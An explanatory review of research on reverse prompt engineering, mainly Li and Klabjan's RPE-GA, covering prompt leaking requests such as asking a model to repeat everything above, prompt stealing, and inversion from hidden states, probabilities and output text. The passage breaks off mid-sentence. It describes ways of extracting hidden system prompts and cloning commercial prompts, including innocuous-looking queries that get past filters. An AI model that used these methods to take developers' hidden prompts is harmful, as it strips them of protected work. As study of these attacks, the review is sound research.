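# Reverse Prompt Engineering: Recovering a Prompt from a Few Outputs of a Language Model

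## What can a model's output reveal about its prompt?

Reverse prompt engineering (RPE) is a method for guessing a hidden prompt from about five answers that a language model gave to it. A language model proposes prompts that could have led to those answers, and RPE runs and revises these guesses over several rounds. Li and Klabjan (2024) first described RPE in *Reverse Prompt Engineering* in November 2024 and published a revised version (Li and Klabjan, 2025) a year later at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

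A prompt is the text someone gives a language model, and the output is the model's response. Most products built on a language model also have a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every user's message and that the user usually cannot see. A customer-service assistant's system prompt might set its name, its tone and which cases it must pass on to a person. When two companies use the same model, much of the difference between their products lies in their system prompts, so each company has a good reason to hide its own.

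Prompts also have commercial value. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Sha and Zhang, 2024) describes companies that hired specialists to write prompts, and others that made money by producing prompts for their users. Some people have legitimate reasons to want a hidden prompt. Li and Klabjan imagine a reader who admires a marketing plan and wants an equally good one for a different product. Someone investigating a harmful text may want to know whether its author asked the model for harmful content.

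### Leaking a prompt and inferring it

The crude way to get a hidden prompt is to ask for it. In prompt leaking, a user sends a message meant to make the model output the prompt, such as a request to repeat everything above. The model can copy the system prompt because it is part of the same input text as the user's message.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tried 20 such requests on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. On the raw version, which continues whatever text it receives, the best request recovered 36.5% of hidden prompts word for word. On the chat version, with an added instruction to keep the prompt secret, no request recovered any prompt exactly. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, note that providers can filter crafted requests because they look different from normal ones. They add that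 leaking is impossible where a service lets users pick only from fixed questions.

Language model inversion, a term that Morris and colleagues introduced, means working back from a model's output to the prompt that produced it, without asking the model to reveal that prompt. Researchers call this prompt stealing when the target is a valuable hidden prompt and the evidence is a service's ordinary inputs and outputs. Refusals and filters do little against it, because every legitimate answer the service gives is also evidence about the prompt.

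### Why the answer is rarely unique

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and, in normal use, draws one at random. So the same prompt gives different texts on different runs. Zhang and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 2 three times which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is nonrenewable. It answered coal each time but worded the explanation differently.

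Ambiguity is harder to deal with when different prompts produce the same output. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both yield "2". It is impossible to tell from the "2" alone which one the user typed. A longer output rules out more prompts, but it seldom leaves only one.

This makes it necessary to decide what counts as success. One goal is the original wording. The other is functional equivalence, the property of two differently worded prompts that produce much the same outputs. Suppose the hidden prompt is:

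> Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old in under 80 words, and end with a question.

And suppose that two people try to recover it:

> Tell a primary-school child how plants make food from sunlight. Keep it to a short paragraph and finish by asking the child something.

> Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old in under 800 words, and end with a question.

The longer guess shares few words with the original but would still work well for someone trying to copy the prompt. The other guess differs from the original by only one character, but its outputs could be ten times too long.

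Both goals appear in the formal definitions. Li and Klabjan write the task as minimising d(p, p′), where p is the original prompt, p′ is the recovered one and d is any measure of the difference between them. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to predict text backwards, instead accepts any prompt in the set {x : S(P(·|x), y) ≤ ε}, whether or not it is the original. Here y is the observed output, P(·|x) is the distribution of outputs that prompt x induces, S measures how far that distribution is from y, and ε is the tolerance.

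Zhang and colleagues say exact recovery is more than is needed to clone an app. The exact words are necessary for forensic work, or for an attacker trying to get a password from somebody's message.

Functional equivalence can be checked only on outputs that someone has seen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and as a futurist afterwards. A person who never types that word collects only the historian's answers. The prompt they infer will match every output they have but miss the original's instruction to switch to a futurist.

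### Hidden states

How much of a prompt can be recovered depends heavily on what the investigator can observe. To produce a token, a model turns the text so far into hidden states, which are lists of numbers, one for each position in the text at each layer of the network. It uses the final list to compute the logits, a score for every possible next token, and then converts those scores into probabilities. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a hidden state has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Someone reading the output sees only one token per step, which leaves out most of this information.

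Before that point, the model's hidden states retain nearly all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. Because the standard components of these models are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it. A search through about 5 billion pairs of prompts found none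 with the same final state.

They also turned the theorem into an algorithm. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the algorithm works from left to right. It tries candidates for the next token, computes the hidden state each would give, and keeps the one that matches. In a test on GPT-2 with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different optimisation method to attack GPT-2's last layer and concluded that its hidden states are as sensitive as the text itself.

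"Invertible" in the title of Nikolaou and colleagues' paper means that a prompt can be recovered from the model's hidden states, not from its output text. The prompts "3-1" and "1+1" have different hidden states, but a model can answer "2" to both. The recovery algorithm needs the model itself and the hidden states at every position, which a chatbot's customers never get. The result should worry people who store or transmit hidden states, for example when several machines share the work of running one model.

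### Weights

Someone with a copy of the model can search for the prompt directly. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search method called SODA. SODA puts a weighted blend of all possible tokens at each position of the unknown prompt and computes what the model would output for that blend. It then adjusts the weights to bring the computed output closer to the observed one. At every step it also rounds the blend to actual tokens and tests them, and it restarts from time to time to avoid getting stuck.

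When SODA also had the logits, it exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens on a 33-million-parameter model, compared with 19.7% for the next-best method. The longest natural text it recovered was 17 tokens, but that maximum doesn't measure how often the search succeeds at that length. A separate test used inputs of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal details, still far shorter than a typical system prompt. SODA recovered none of them in full but placed 139 private tokens correctly, less than 1% of those present.

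Ye and colleagues use the weights differently. Their method, Inv²A, trains a small network to translate a model's text outputs into the model's internal numerical representation, from which the same model writes out the prompt. It needs the weights but not the logits, so it works only on open models. On Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 10.4% of ordinary user prompts exactly, averaged over eight datasets. It recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, but GPT-4o, standing in for human judges, scored the same recoveries 94.2 out of 100, which suggests that they kept the prompts' function but not their exact wording.

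### Probabilities

Research on language model inversion began with the probabilities that some services return along with the text. Morris and colleagues noticed in 2023 that the probabilities for a single next token contain information about words much earlier in the text. When they replaced one word in a passage with a synonym, the probabilities still differed slightly many words later, mostly among tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose. They then trained an inversion model on 2.33 million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from these probabilities. It exactly recovered 27% of prompts given to Llama 2 7B and 23% of those given to the chat version.

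Even when a service withholds the full list of token scores, users can rebuild it if they can add a bonus to a chosen token's score. The smallest bonus that makes a token the model's top choice shows how far its score was behind the leader's. But the procedure has to run for every token in the vocabulary, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes hundreds of thousands of queries for one prompt.

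Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that most of those queries are unnecessary. The logit of token i is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state h, written wᵢ·h. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the difference between the log-probabilities of tokens i and j is (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h. Recovering h, up to a fixed transformation, therefore takes only slightly more probabilities than h has entries. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cuts the number of probabilities needed per step from 100,277 to roughly 4,600.

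The saving let their method, PILS, use the probabilities from dozens of successive steps, which matters because some details of a prompt affect the output only after several words. PILS recovered 60% of code-related prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly. The best earlier method that used probabilities recovered 8%, and the best earlier method overall, which used only text, recovered 17%. PILS did less well in other tests, recovering 13% of conversational prompts to the same model and 22% of code prompts to the newer Llama 3.

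### Text alone

Most people who want to recover a prompt have only black-box access, meaning they see only the text that the model returns. This makes recovery much harder. Skapars and colleagues tested inputs of fewer than four tokens. SODA recovered 99.9% of them from the full logits for one output token, but only 16.7% from a hundred tokens of plain text, even though it still had the model's weights. Adding the top token's logit at each step raised that to 69%.

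The 2024 methods compensated for the missing numbers by using knowledge of what prompts tend to look like. In February of that year, Sha and Zhang sorted prompts into direct questions, prompts that assign the model a role, and prompts that include worked examples. They trained classifiers to guess the type from an answer, and then which of 15 roles, or how many examples, the prompt contained. ChatGPT reconstructed the basic question, and the method added the predicted role or examples to it. For role-based prompts, knowing the role raised the similarity between answers to the reconstructed prompts and the original answers from 0.616 to 0.703.

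*DORY* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's uncertainty about the words in its output to recover the prompt. This uncertainty was 40 to 61% lower for words that also appear in the prompt than for the rest. DORY has a language model draft a prompt, uses the low-uncertainty words as hints, and compares them with the low-uncertainty words in the draft's own output to identify what does not belong. It requires no training, but it needs several example pairs of outputs and prompts. It also needs the probabilities of the output tokens, so it is not strictly a text-only method.

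Li and Klabjan compared RPE with output2prompt, the strongest text-only method of that year, by Zhang and colleagues. Output2prompt is an inversion model based on T5, an older text-to-text network from Google, and has 222 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues collected 64 outputs for each of 30,000 prompts and trained the network to produce the prompt from the outputs. They encoded each output separately and then joined the results, because the memory needed to encode all 64 as one text would grow with the square of its length. With separate encoding, memory grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. This reduced accuracy modestly, and training took four hours on a single graphics card.

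They compared it with a general-purpose language model that saw two worked examples of the task and no training. The targets were prompts to Llama 2 Chat:

| | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1% |
| Language model with two examples | 94.1 | 25.9 | 4.0% |

Cosine similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning, using numerical representations (embeddings) of them. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words they share. Both run up to 100 here. The untrained language model scores almost as well as output2prompt on cosine similarity but is five times worse on exact matches. Zhang and colleagues tested leaking requests that recovered no prompt exactly and still averaged 85.8 on cosine similarity. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting the measure because nearly everything scores high on it. A cosine similarity in the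 nineties is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least about wording.

In a typical success, the output2prompt network recovered the hidden prompt "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" as "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?" The two prompts are functionally the same, though the recovered one mentions Shinto, a detail that probably came from the answers.

The results were much worse outside the training data. With outputs from GPT-3.5, the exact-match rate fell to 9%. On prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, BLEU fell to 2.5 and there were almost no exact matches. Ye and colleagues later retrained output2prompt on eight other collections of prompts, giving it one output per prompt, and it recovered an average of 4% of prompts exactly.

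The number of outputs is also a practical problem. Someone with access to an app can query it until they have 64 answers that all depend on its system prompt, but someone who finds an impressive text online has only that text and perhaps a few more like it. Li and Klabjan objected to output2prompt's use of 64 outputs, to its training, and to its results on unfamiliar prompts, where it sometimes returned strings that were not language.

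"Reverse Prompt Engineering" presents RPE as the first study of inversion with text-only access, few outputs and no training examples. The combination is new. DORY and the language model with two examples also required no training, but both needed examples to copy from, and DORY needed probabilities too. RPE gets only the plain text of five outputs and relies on what a general-purpose language model has already learned about how people write prompts.

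## How does the method turn five outputs into one prompt?

A hidden prompt p produces n texts, which Li and Klabjan call answers and write as the set A = {a₁, …, aₙ}. In their main experiments, n is 5. The goal of RPE is to find a guess p′ that minimises d(p, p′), using only A.

RPE cannot compute d(p, p′) because the original prompt p is hidden. Instead, it runs a candidate prompt p′ on a language model and compares the response with the answers in A, assuming that prompts which lead to similar text are probably similar. Li and Klabjan build up to the full method through three simpler variants.

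### From one answer to five

In the simplest variant, one-answer-one-shot, Li and Klabjan show a language model a single answer and ask it for the prompt. In their example, the hidden prompt asks for two start-up ideas in business software, each with a compelling mission, an interesting name and some use of AI, and rules out cryptocurrency and blockchain. The answer proposed InsightXpress, which analyses customer-service conversations, and SentinelGuard, which detects cyberattacks. From this, GPT-3.5 guessed that the user had asked for "innovative ideas or solutions for improving customer service, data analytics, and cybersecurity" in the enterprise sector.

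The model chose customer service and cybersecurity itself, but the guessed prompt included them as if the user had asked for them. It also omitted the number of ideas, the missions and the AI. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PRSA*, had much the same problem when they tried to copy commercial prompts from one example of an input and its output. The guessed prompts contained details of that particular input, so they worked badly on others. To address this, they found and masked those words afterwards, whereas Li and Klabjan collect more answers.

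In five-answers-one-shot, the model sees all five answers and is told that they came from one prompt. In the start-up example, cybersecurity might turn up in one or two answers, but all five contain two ideas, each with a mission and some AI. The new guess included these shared features and dropped customer service and data analytics.

This works only to the extent that the answers vary where the prompt left the model free. One prompt in Li and Klabjan's tests allowed only a drawing made of keyboard symbols, and its five answers were identical, so the last four added no information. A model's habits can also cause errors. If it ends every answer with an offer of further help, that offer looks like something the prompt required. Prohibitions are even harder to recover. The five answers to the start-up prompt contain ten ideas, none of which involve blockchain, but a model might also leave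 blockchain out if the prompt never mentioned it.

In five-answers-five-shots, the model writes five candidate prompts instead of one. RPE runs each candidate once, scores the response by its similarity to the five answers, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

### The score

The measure of similarity is ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that two texts share. Take these two sentences:

> Plants make food from sunlight.

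> Plants use sunlight to make sugar.

The two sentences share three words: "plants", "make" and "sunlight". Dividing three by the five words in the first sentence gives 0.60, and dividing it by the six words in the second gives 0.50. A common way to combine these scores is to divide twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both sentences, which gives 6/11, or about 0.55. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and does not count synonyms as matches.

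Li and Klabjan do not state which of these forms they use, and the choice could matter. If the score is the share of an answer's words that also occur in the response, long responses have an advantage because they contain more words that might match. A candidate prompt could then score higher by leaving out the original's length limit. Dividing by the length of the response favours short responses instead. The combined form penalises both missing and extra words.

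Each response gets five ROUGE-1 scores, one for each answer, and RPE has to turn them into a single number. The mean is the obvious choice, but it can be unfair to a good candidate. If someone ran the original start-up prompt a sixth time, the response might contain a cybersecurity company and closely match one of the five answers while sharing few words with the other four. Li and Klabjan therefore average the mean and the maximum:

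s = (mean + max) / 2

The following invented scores for three candidates show how much depends on the rule:

| | Scores against the five answers | Mean | Maximum | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.42, 0.38, 0.61, 0.40, 0.39 | 0.440 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.64 | 0.288 | 0.640 | 0.464 |

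Candidate 1 ranks first on the combined score. Using the mean alone would put candidate 2 first, since its response moderately resembles every answer, and using the maximum alone would favor candidate 3, which looks like a guess built around one answer.

With five answers, the formula effectively gives the best match a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. This risks favouring a candidate that names cybersecurity outright, because it will match the cybersecurity answer well. The extra answers were meant to prevent this error, but the other four have a combined weight of only 0.4.

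Li and Klabjan's procedure picks the highest-scoring candidate it has, and no particular score counts as success. Five answers to one prompt differ from one another, so even the original prompt would usually score well below 1. One could estimate a realistic ceiling by scoring each real answer against the other four, but the procedure does not include this step.

### Rewriting the candidates

RPE-GA, the full method, begins where five-answers-five-shots ends, with m = 5 scored candidates. It then tries to improve them over k = 5 rounds. In each round, it does the following with every candidate:

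1. A language model compares the candidate's response with the real answers and lists the differences.
2. The model summarises those differences.
3. The model rewrites the candidate, using the summary as a guide.
4. RPE-GA runs the new candidate and scores its response in the same way as before.

This adds five new candidates to the five old ones. RPE-GA keeps the best five of the ten and starts the next round. After the last round, it returns the candidate with the highest score.

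Suppose the hidden prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a ten-year-old, in under 80 words and ending with a question. A first candidate might be just "Explain photosynthesis," which produces a 300-word response with a chemical equation. The list of differences would then include that the real answers are much shorter, avoid technical terms and end with a question. A rewritten candidate might be "Explain photosynthesis to a child in one short paragraph, and end with a question." The next comparison would show fewer differences. The method would probably never recover the exact 80-word limit, since answers of 60 to 75 words would also fit a limit of 100 or a request for about 70.

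The comparison produces a list of differences that suggests what to change in a candidate prompt, whereas a score of 0.3 would show only that the candidate is poor. But some of the differences will come from random sampling, such as which companies the model invented, and the rewriting model has to leave these out of the prompt.

Each round keeps the best m of the 2m old and new candidates, so the best score can never fall from one round to the next, even if some rewrites are bad. The 2025 version specifies this rule. In 2024, Li and Klabjan described the step less clearly, as replacing the old candidates with the new ones.

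### Cost and choice of model

With n, m and k all set to 5, recovering one prompt takes 230 calls to a language model, with about 100,000 tokens of input and about 30,000 tokens of output. Li and Klabjan do not break down the 230 calls, but their description implies that 30 run candidate prompts, five at the start and five in each round, which leaves 200 for writing guesses, comparing texts and rewriting.

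The paper compares this with the 1.92 million calls needed to collect output2prompt's training data. RPE-GA would have to recover more than 8,000 prompts to use as many. It therefore needs far fewer calls to recover a few prompts, but training output2prompt once is better for recovering prompts in bulk, provided that the trained model handles the prompts in question.

Besides five outputs from the hidden prompt, the investigator needs a model on which to run the candidate prompts, ideally the one that wrote the outputs. Li and Klabjan's formal description uses the same symbol, LLM, for the model that answers the hidden prompt and the model that tests the candidates. Someone who finds five texts online may not know which model wrote them.

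RPE used GPT-3.5 as its backbone in every experiment, including those where the answers came from Llama 2 Chat. Li and Klabjan do not specify which of the two models ran the candidate prompts in those cases. If it was GPT-3.5, the score reflected both the fit of the candidate prompt and the difference in style between the models, so even a perfect guess would have lost points because of the style difference.

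### Weaknesses of the search

The "GA" in RPE-GA stands for genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. A standard genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the fittest, alters some at random (mutation) and combines parts of two parents into a child (crossover). RPE-GA also keeps a population and selects the fittest, but instead of altering candidates at random, it rewrites them to address a list of faults. Li and Klabjan do not describe a crossover step, and they call the method only "inspired by" the genetic algorithm.

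RPE-GA revises its five candidates separately and discards the weakest after each round. Because it has no crossover, it can't combine one candidate's correct audience with another's correct length. A candidate can only get both right through its own revisions.

A more serious problem is luck, because RPE-GA judges each candidate on one randomly drawn response. If two candidates would average 0.50 and 0.46 over many runs, and single runs vary by about 0.05 either way, the worse one could easily score 0.50 on a run where the better one scores 0.47. As Li and Klabjan describe the loop, a surviving candidate carries its old response and score into the next round, so a lucky score is never checked. The highest of 30 such scores is likely to be partly luck. Running every candidate three times and averaging the scores would reduce the problem and add 60 calls to the 230.

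The score also rewards similar outputs, while the formal problem is to recover a similar prompt, and more runs would not fix this mismatch. When Suhail and colleagues retested RPE-GA in 2026, they found cosine similarities of 88.8 between responses and 65.3 between prompts. The score is a poor guide to the original wording, but it is suitable if the goal is a functionally equivalent prompt. Sha and Zhang argue that similarity of answers is the better measure of prompt stealing.

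Word counts are also a crude measure of how similar two outputs are. An instruction to write about photosynthesis affects much of an answer's vocabulary, but an instruction to end with a question may affect only the last ten words, so a candidate prompt that omits it scores only slightly lower. The rewriting step can add the missing instruction, but the method keeps or discards the corrected candidate based on its score, and variation between runs can hide a small gain.

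### What each part contributes

In an ablation study on three test sets of 100 prompts each, Li and Klabjan removed or changed one component of the method at a time. RPE-GA recovered better prompts than every simpler variant on all three sets. Among the variants without rewriting, five-answers-five-shots did best, which supports making several guesses and choosing among them by score. RPE-GA did worse when its score used only the mean or only the maximum than when it combined the two.

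The scoring rule chooses candidates by their outputs, but the ablation compares the recovered prompts with the originals, so the test is not circular. The rule tends to select better prompts. Li and Klabjan did not report other ways to weight the mean and the maximum, so equal weights may not be the best choice.

The evidence for the rewriting step is less clear. Five-answers-five-shots chooses from 5 candidates, whereas RPE-GA produces 30 over its six sets of guesses, so some of RPE-GA's advantage could come from having more attempts. Comparing RPE-GA with a variant that asks for 30 guesses at the start, runs them all and keeps the best would settle this, but the study includes no such variant. The ablation therefore supports the whole loop but doesn't show how much the lists of differences contribute.

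### Was it the first?

In 2024, Li and Klabjan claimed to be the first to meet two conditions, black-box and zero-shot. Zero-shot here means no training and no examples beyond the hidden prompt's outputs. The 2025 version adds a third condition, limited data.

Reverse Prompt Engineering credits earlier research that used language models to write and improve prompts, and explains how its own problem differs. A prompt optimiser starts with a known task and typically has more than 50 pairs of inputs and correct outputs, so it can count how many answers a prompt gets right. RPE has five outputs and no inputs, and a task like writing a marketing plan has no single right answer to check against. Despite these differences, both approaches repeatedly propose a prompt, test it and revise it.

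Their reference list omits three closely related works from earlier in 2024. None of the three methods meets all of RPE's conditions:

- Sha and Zhang trained their classifiers on 500 prompts, so their method is not zero-shot.
- DORY, by Gao and colleagues, needs token probabilities and example pairs, so it is neither text-only nor zero-shot.
- PRSA can work from one input and its output, using text alone. But it also needs to know the prompt's category, and it learns from a public collection of prompts in that category, so it is not zero-shot either.

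But Sha and Zhang also tested a baseline without the classifiers, in which they gave ChatGPT one answer and asked what question could have led to it. This baseline is nearly identical to one-answer-one-shot, and it met all three conditions nine months before RPE appeared. In their tests, telling ChatGPT to act as a prompt reconstructor raised the similarity to the original prompts from 0.832 to 0.865, while adding a worked example lowered it to 0.813. So Li and Klabjan were not strictly the first to try inversion under these conditions, although they were apparently the first to make it the main subject of a study.

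Parts of the loop have precedents too. DORY also tests a draft prompt by its output. PRSA repeatedly feeds the differences between two outputs back to a language model, much as RPE-GA does, but it does this with public prompts to learn what matters in a category before working on the hidden one. RPE-GA applies the feedback directly to the hidden prompt's outputs and selects among several candidates. That design supports a claim of novelty better than the conditions do.

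## How close do the recovered prompts come to the originals?

Li and Klabjan tested RPE-GA on prompts from five public collections. The prompts in Awesome ChatGPT Prompts give the model a role, such as food critic or Python interpreter, with detailed rules. MetaMathQA contains maths word problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Alpaca-GPT4 has simple instructions, and Dolly Creative Writing has creative tasks. To limit the cost, Li and Klabjan used three sets of 100 prompts: a mixed set with 20 from each collection, an easy set from Alpaca-GPT4 and a hard set from Awesome ChatGPT Prompts.

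GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat 7B each answered the prompts, and RPE-GA ran on GPT-3.5 in both cases. Li and Klabjan measured the cosine similarity between each recovered prompt and its original. The similarity depends on which embedding model turns the texts into numbers, so they averaged over four: text-embedding-ada-002 ("ada-002") and text-embedding-3-large from OpenAI, and the open models bge-m3 and gtr-t5-large.

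| | GPT-3.5 outputs | Llama 2 Chat outputs |
|---|---|---|
| RPE-GA's cosine similarity on the mixed set | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| Drop on the hard set | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Average lead over output2prompt on all three sets | 9.5% | 5.1% |

RPE-GA beat output2prompt on every set, whichever model wrote the outputs. Its lead was smaller on Llama 2 Chat outputs, because output2prompt had been trained on outputs from that model. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, output2prompt's cosine similarity fell from 96.7 on Llama 2 Chat outputs to 93.0 on GPT-3.5 outputs. GPT-3.5 outputs also suit RPE-GA because it runs on GPT-3.5.

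Li and Klabjan do not say whether their percentages are percentage points or relative changes. This makes little difference to the drop on the hard set, where RPE-GA scored 73.0 on GPT-3.5 outputs if the 7.1% is in points and 74.4 if it is relative. It makes more difference to RPE-GA's lead over output2prompt. RPE-GA's average over the three sets must be about 77 on GPT-3.5 outputs, so output2prompt's is about 67 if the lead is in points and 70 if it is relative.

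### Easy and hard prompts

RPE-GA did better on the mixed set than on the easy one, even though the mixed set includes 20 of the hard prompts. Li and Klabjan attribute this to the maths problems. A model that solves a word problem tends to restate it first. If the prompt asks how many apples Maya has left after buying 12 and giving away 5, an answer that begins "Maya buys 12 apples and gives away 5" contains most of the prompt. A simple instruction from Alpaca-GPT4 often gets a long answer full of unrequested material, and RPE-GA has to infer which parts the prompt required.

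The hard prompts restrict the output with rules such as "do not write explanations", which removes much of the text that could have contained clues. The most extreme example is the prompt that produced the five identical keyboard-symbol drawings. Someone can tell from the drawings what the user wanted drawn, but not that the system prompt allowed for any object or banned explanations.

RPE-GA still returned a coherent sentence for this prompt, while output2prompt returned strings that were not language. Li and Klabjan treat this as an advantage of RPE-GA, though they also list such prompts among the method's limitations. Coherence is weak evidence of accuracy, because GPT-3.5 writes fluent sentences whether or not its guess is correct, whereas readers can at least tell from garbled text that the recovery has failed.

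The hard set lowered the score less on Llama 2 Chat's outputs than on GPT-3.5's. Perhaps Llama 2 Chat followed the restrictions less strictly, so its outputs revealed more about the prompts, but Li and Klabjan did not look into this.

### System prompts

For system prompts, Li and Klabjan compared RPE-GA with a second version of output2prompt, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on GPT-3.5 outputs. This version gets its 64 outputs from four requests for 16 short items each: sentences describing the assistant, questions a user could ask it, scenarios for using it, and comparisons with ChatGPT. These requests are innocent enough to pass a filter, but in effect they ask about the system prompt. RPE-GA uses only five answers to one ordinary request.

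Even so, RPE-GA scored 2.3% higher than output2prompt on the hard set with ada-002 and 8.1% higher with text-embedding-3-large. Li and Klabjan also tested output2prompt with only five of its 64 items, chosen at random, and RPE-GA led by 20.4% with text-embedding-3-large. When both methods had the same five answers, the lead was 11.7%. The 11.7% is the fairer figure, since five short items contain much less information than five full answers. But output2prompt had been trained on short items, so the full answers differed from its training data.

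The prompts were also unfamiliar to output2prompt. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write its training prompts from the names and descriptions of about 26,000 custom chatbots. These prompts were around 200 tokens each and always started with "GPT Description:", and output2prompt learned to write in that form. One example from Li and Klabjan is a system prompt that tells the model to act as an estate agent and find homes to suit a client's budget, lifestyle and preferred location, followed by a user's request for a single-storey family house near downtown Istanbul.

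Output2prompt produced a long advertisement for "a specialized GPT designed to assist individuals in finding their dream homes", with placeholders for unknown words where the chatbot's name should be. RPE-GA's version was shorter and read like a real prompt, but it wrongly included the user's request, beginning "Help a client find their dream single-story family house near downtown Istanbul". This error is hard to avoid when all five outputs answer the same user message. Output2prompt's version would be better for cloning the assistant, despite its style, because it would also work for a client looking for a flat in Ankara.

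Zhang and colleagues tested output2prompt on 103 prompts from the same collection as the hard set, with GPT-3.5 outputs and ada-002. It scored 83.9 without further training and 92.0 after tuning on 50 other prompts from the collection. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Li and Klabjan reported that RPE-GA scored 90.1 on the mixed set with ada-002 and 4.8% lower on the hard set, which is about 85 or 86. RPE-GA therefore has the advantage when the investigator has no sample prompts and only a few outputs. With 50 sample prompts and the chance to ask the assistant questions, output2prompt seems to do better.

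### What cosine similarity hides

These scores depend on the embedding model. In the same version of the paper, the prompts that RPE-GA recovered from GPT-3.5 outputs on the mixed set scored 90.1% with ada-002, and the same prompts scored 71.2% with text-embedding-3-large.

One can picture each text's embedding as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows u and v:

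cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity can in principle be anything from −1 to 1, and papers often multiply it by 100. If the vectors for different texts were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would score about 0. But many embedding models produce vectors that all point in similar directions, so even unrelated texts get a high score.

For ada-002, that baseline seems to be about 0.7. There appears to be no formal study of it, but users of OpenAI's developer forum have reported similar figures. In the thread *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, one user compared a sentence about a recession with one about tulips and got 0.70. A post in *Embedding Results Scale Seems Off* gives the model's whole range as 0.7 to 1. *The Chronicles of RAG* (2024), which used ada-002 to match questions with passages, found a large overlap between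 the scores of matching and non-matching pairs.

If unrelated texts score 70, a score of 90.1 is about two-thirds of the way from unrelated to identical, and 85 is halfway. Unrelated prompts may score higher than 70 because they are all instructions to a model, which makes them somewhat alike. Comparing each recovered prompt with a different original from the same test set would give an estimate of this baseline, but Li and Klabjan don't report one.

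*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosine similarities from six other embedding models with human ratings of sentence similarity. When one model gave pairs of sentences a cosine of about 0.8, people rated those pairs 0.763 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For another model, the average rating at the same cosine was 0.189. Yet all six models ranked the pairs almost equally well. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model.

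On this evidence, the ranking of two methods is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. RPE-GA's leads of 2.3% with ada-002 and 8.1% with text-embedding-3-large could be much the same improvement measured on two different scales. Averaging over four embedding models doesn't solve this, because models with more widely spread scores affect the average more. When Li and Klabjan used only the two OpenAI embedding models, RPE-GA led output2prompt by 10.9% on GPT-3.5 outputs and 6.2% on Llama 2 Chat outputs. When they added the two open models, the leads were 9.5% and 5.1%.

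A more basic problem is that closeness of meaning is not the same as working alike. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each recovered prompt was likely to produce similar outputs to the original. These are their results for output2prompt on the role prompts and on ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that ChatGPT users had shared:

| Test prompts | Cosine similarity | BLEU | GPT-4o expected similar outputs |
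|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, no tuning | 84.2 | 2.5 | 43.8% |
| Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, no tuning | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77.2% |
| Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, tuned on 50 | 92.0 | 14.7 | 54.5% |

Without tuning, the two collections have almost the same cosine similarity, but GPT-4o approved of far more recovered prompts in one than in the other. Tuning raised the cosine similarity by eight points but lowered GPT-4o's approval. Zhang and colleagues warn that this judgement is noisy, since models often reject prompts that are nearly equivalent, so the lower approval doesn't prove that tuning made the prompts worse. But a cosine similarity of 84 is clearly weak evidence that a recovered prompt would work.

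Zhang and colleagues reported other measures besides cosine similarity, but Li and Klabjan reported only cosine similarity for recovery. They describe RPE's prompts as "functionally aligned" with the originals, but in this comparison they did not run the final prompts and compare the responses with the original ones.

### The 2026 retest

In July 2026, Suhail and colleagues compared RPE-GA and output2prompt with their own method, previous-token prediction (PTP), which trains a language model to write backwards. The target model first generates a text of up to 256 tokens from each token in its vocabulary, about 150,000 texts in all. PTP then reverses the tokens in each text, so that "How does it affect the body?" becomes "? body the affect it does how", and trains a new model from scratch to continue the reversed texts. By learning to predict the next token in reversed text, the new model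 learns what tends to come before a given passage.

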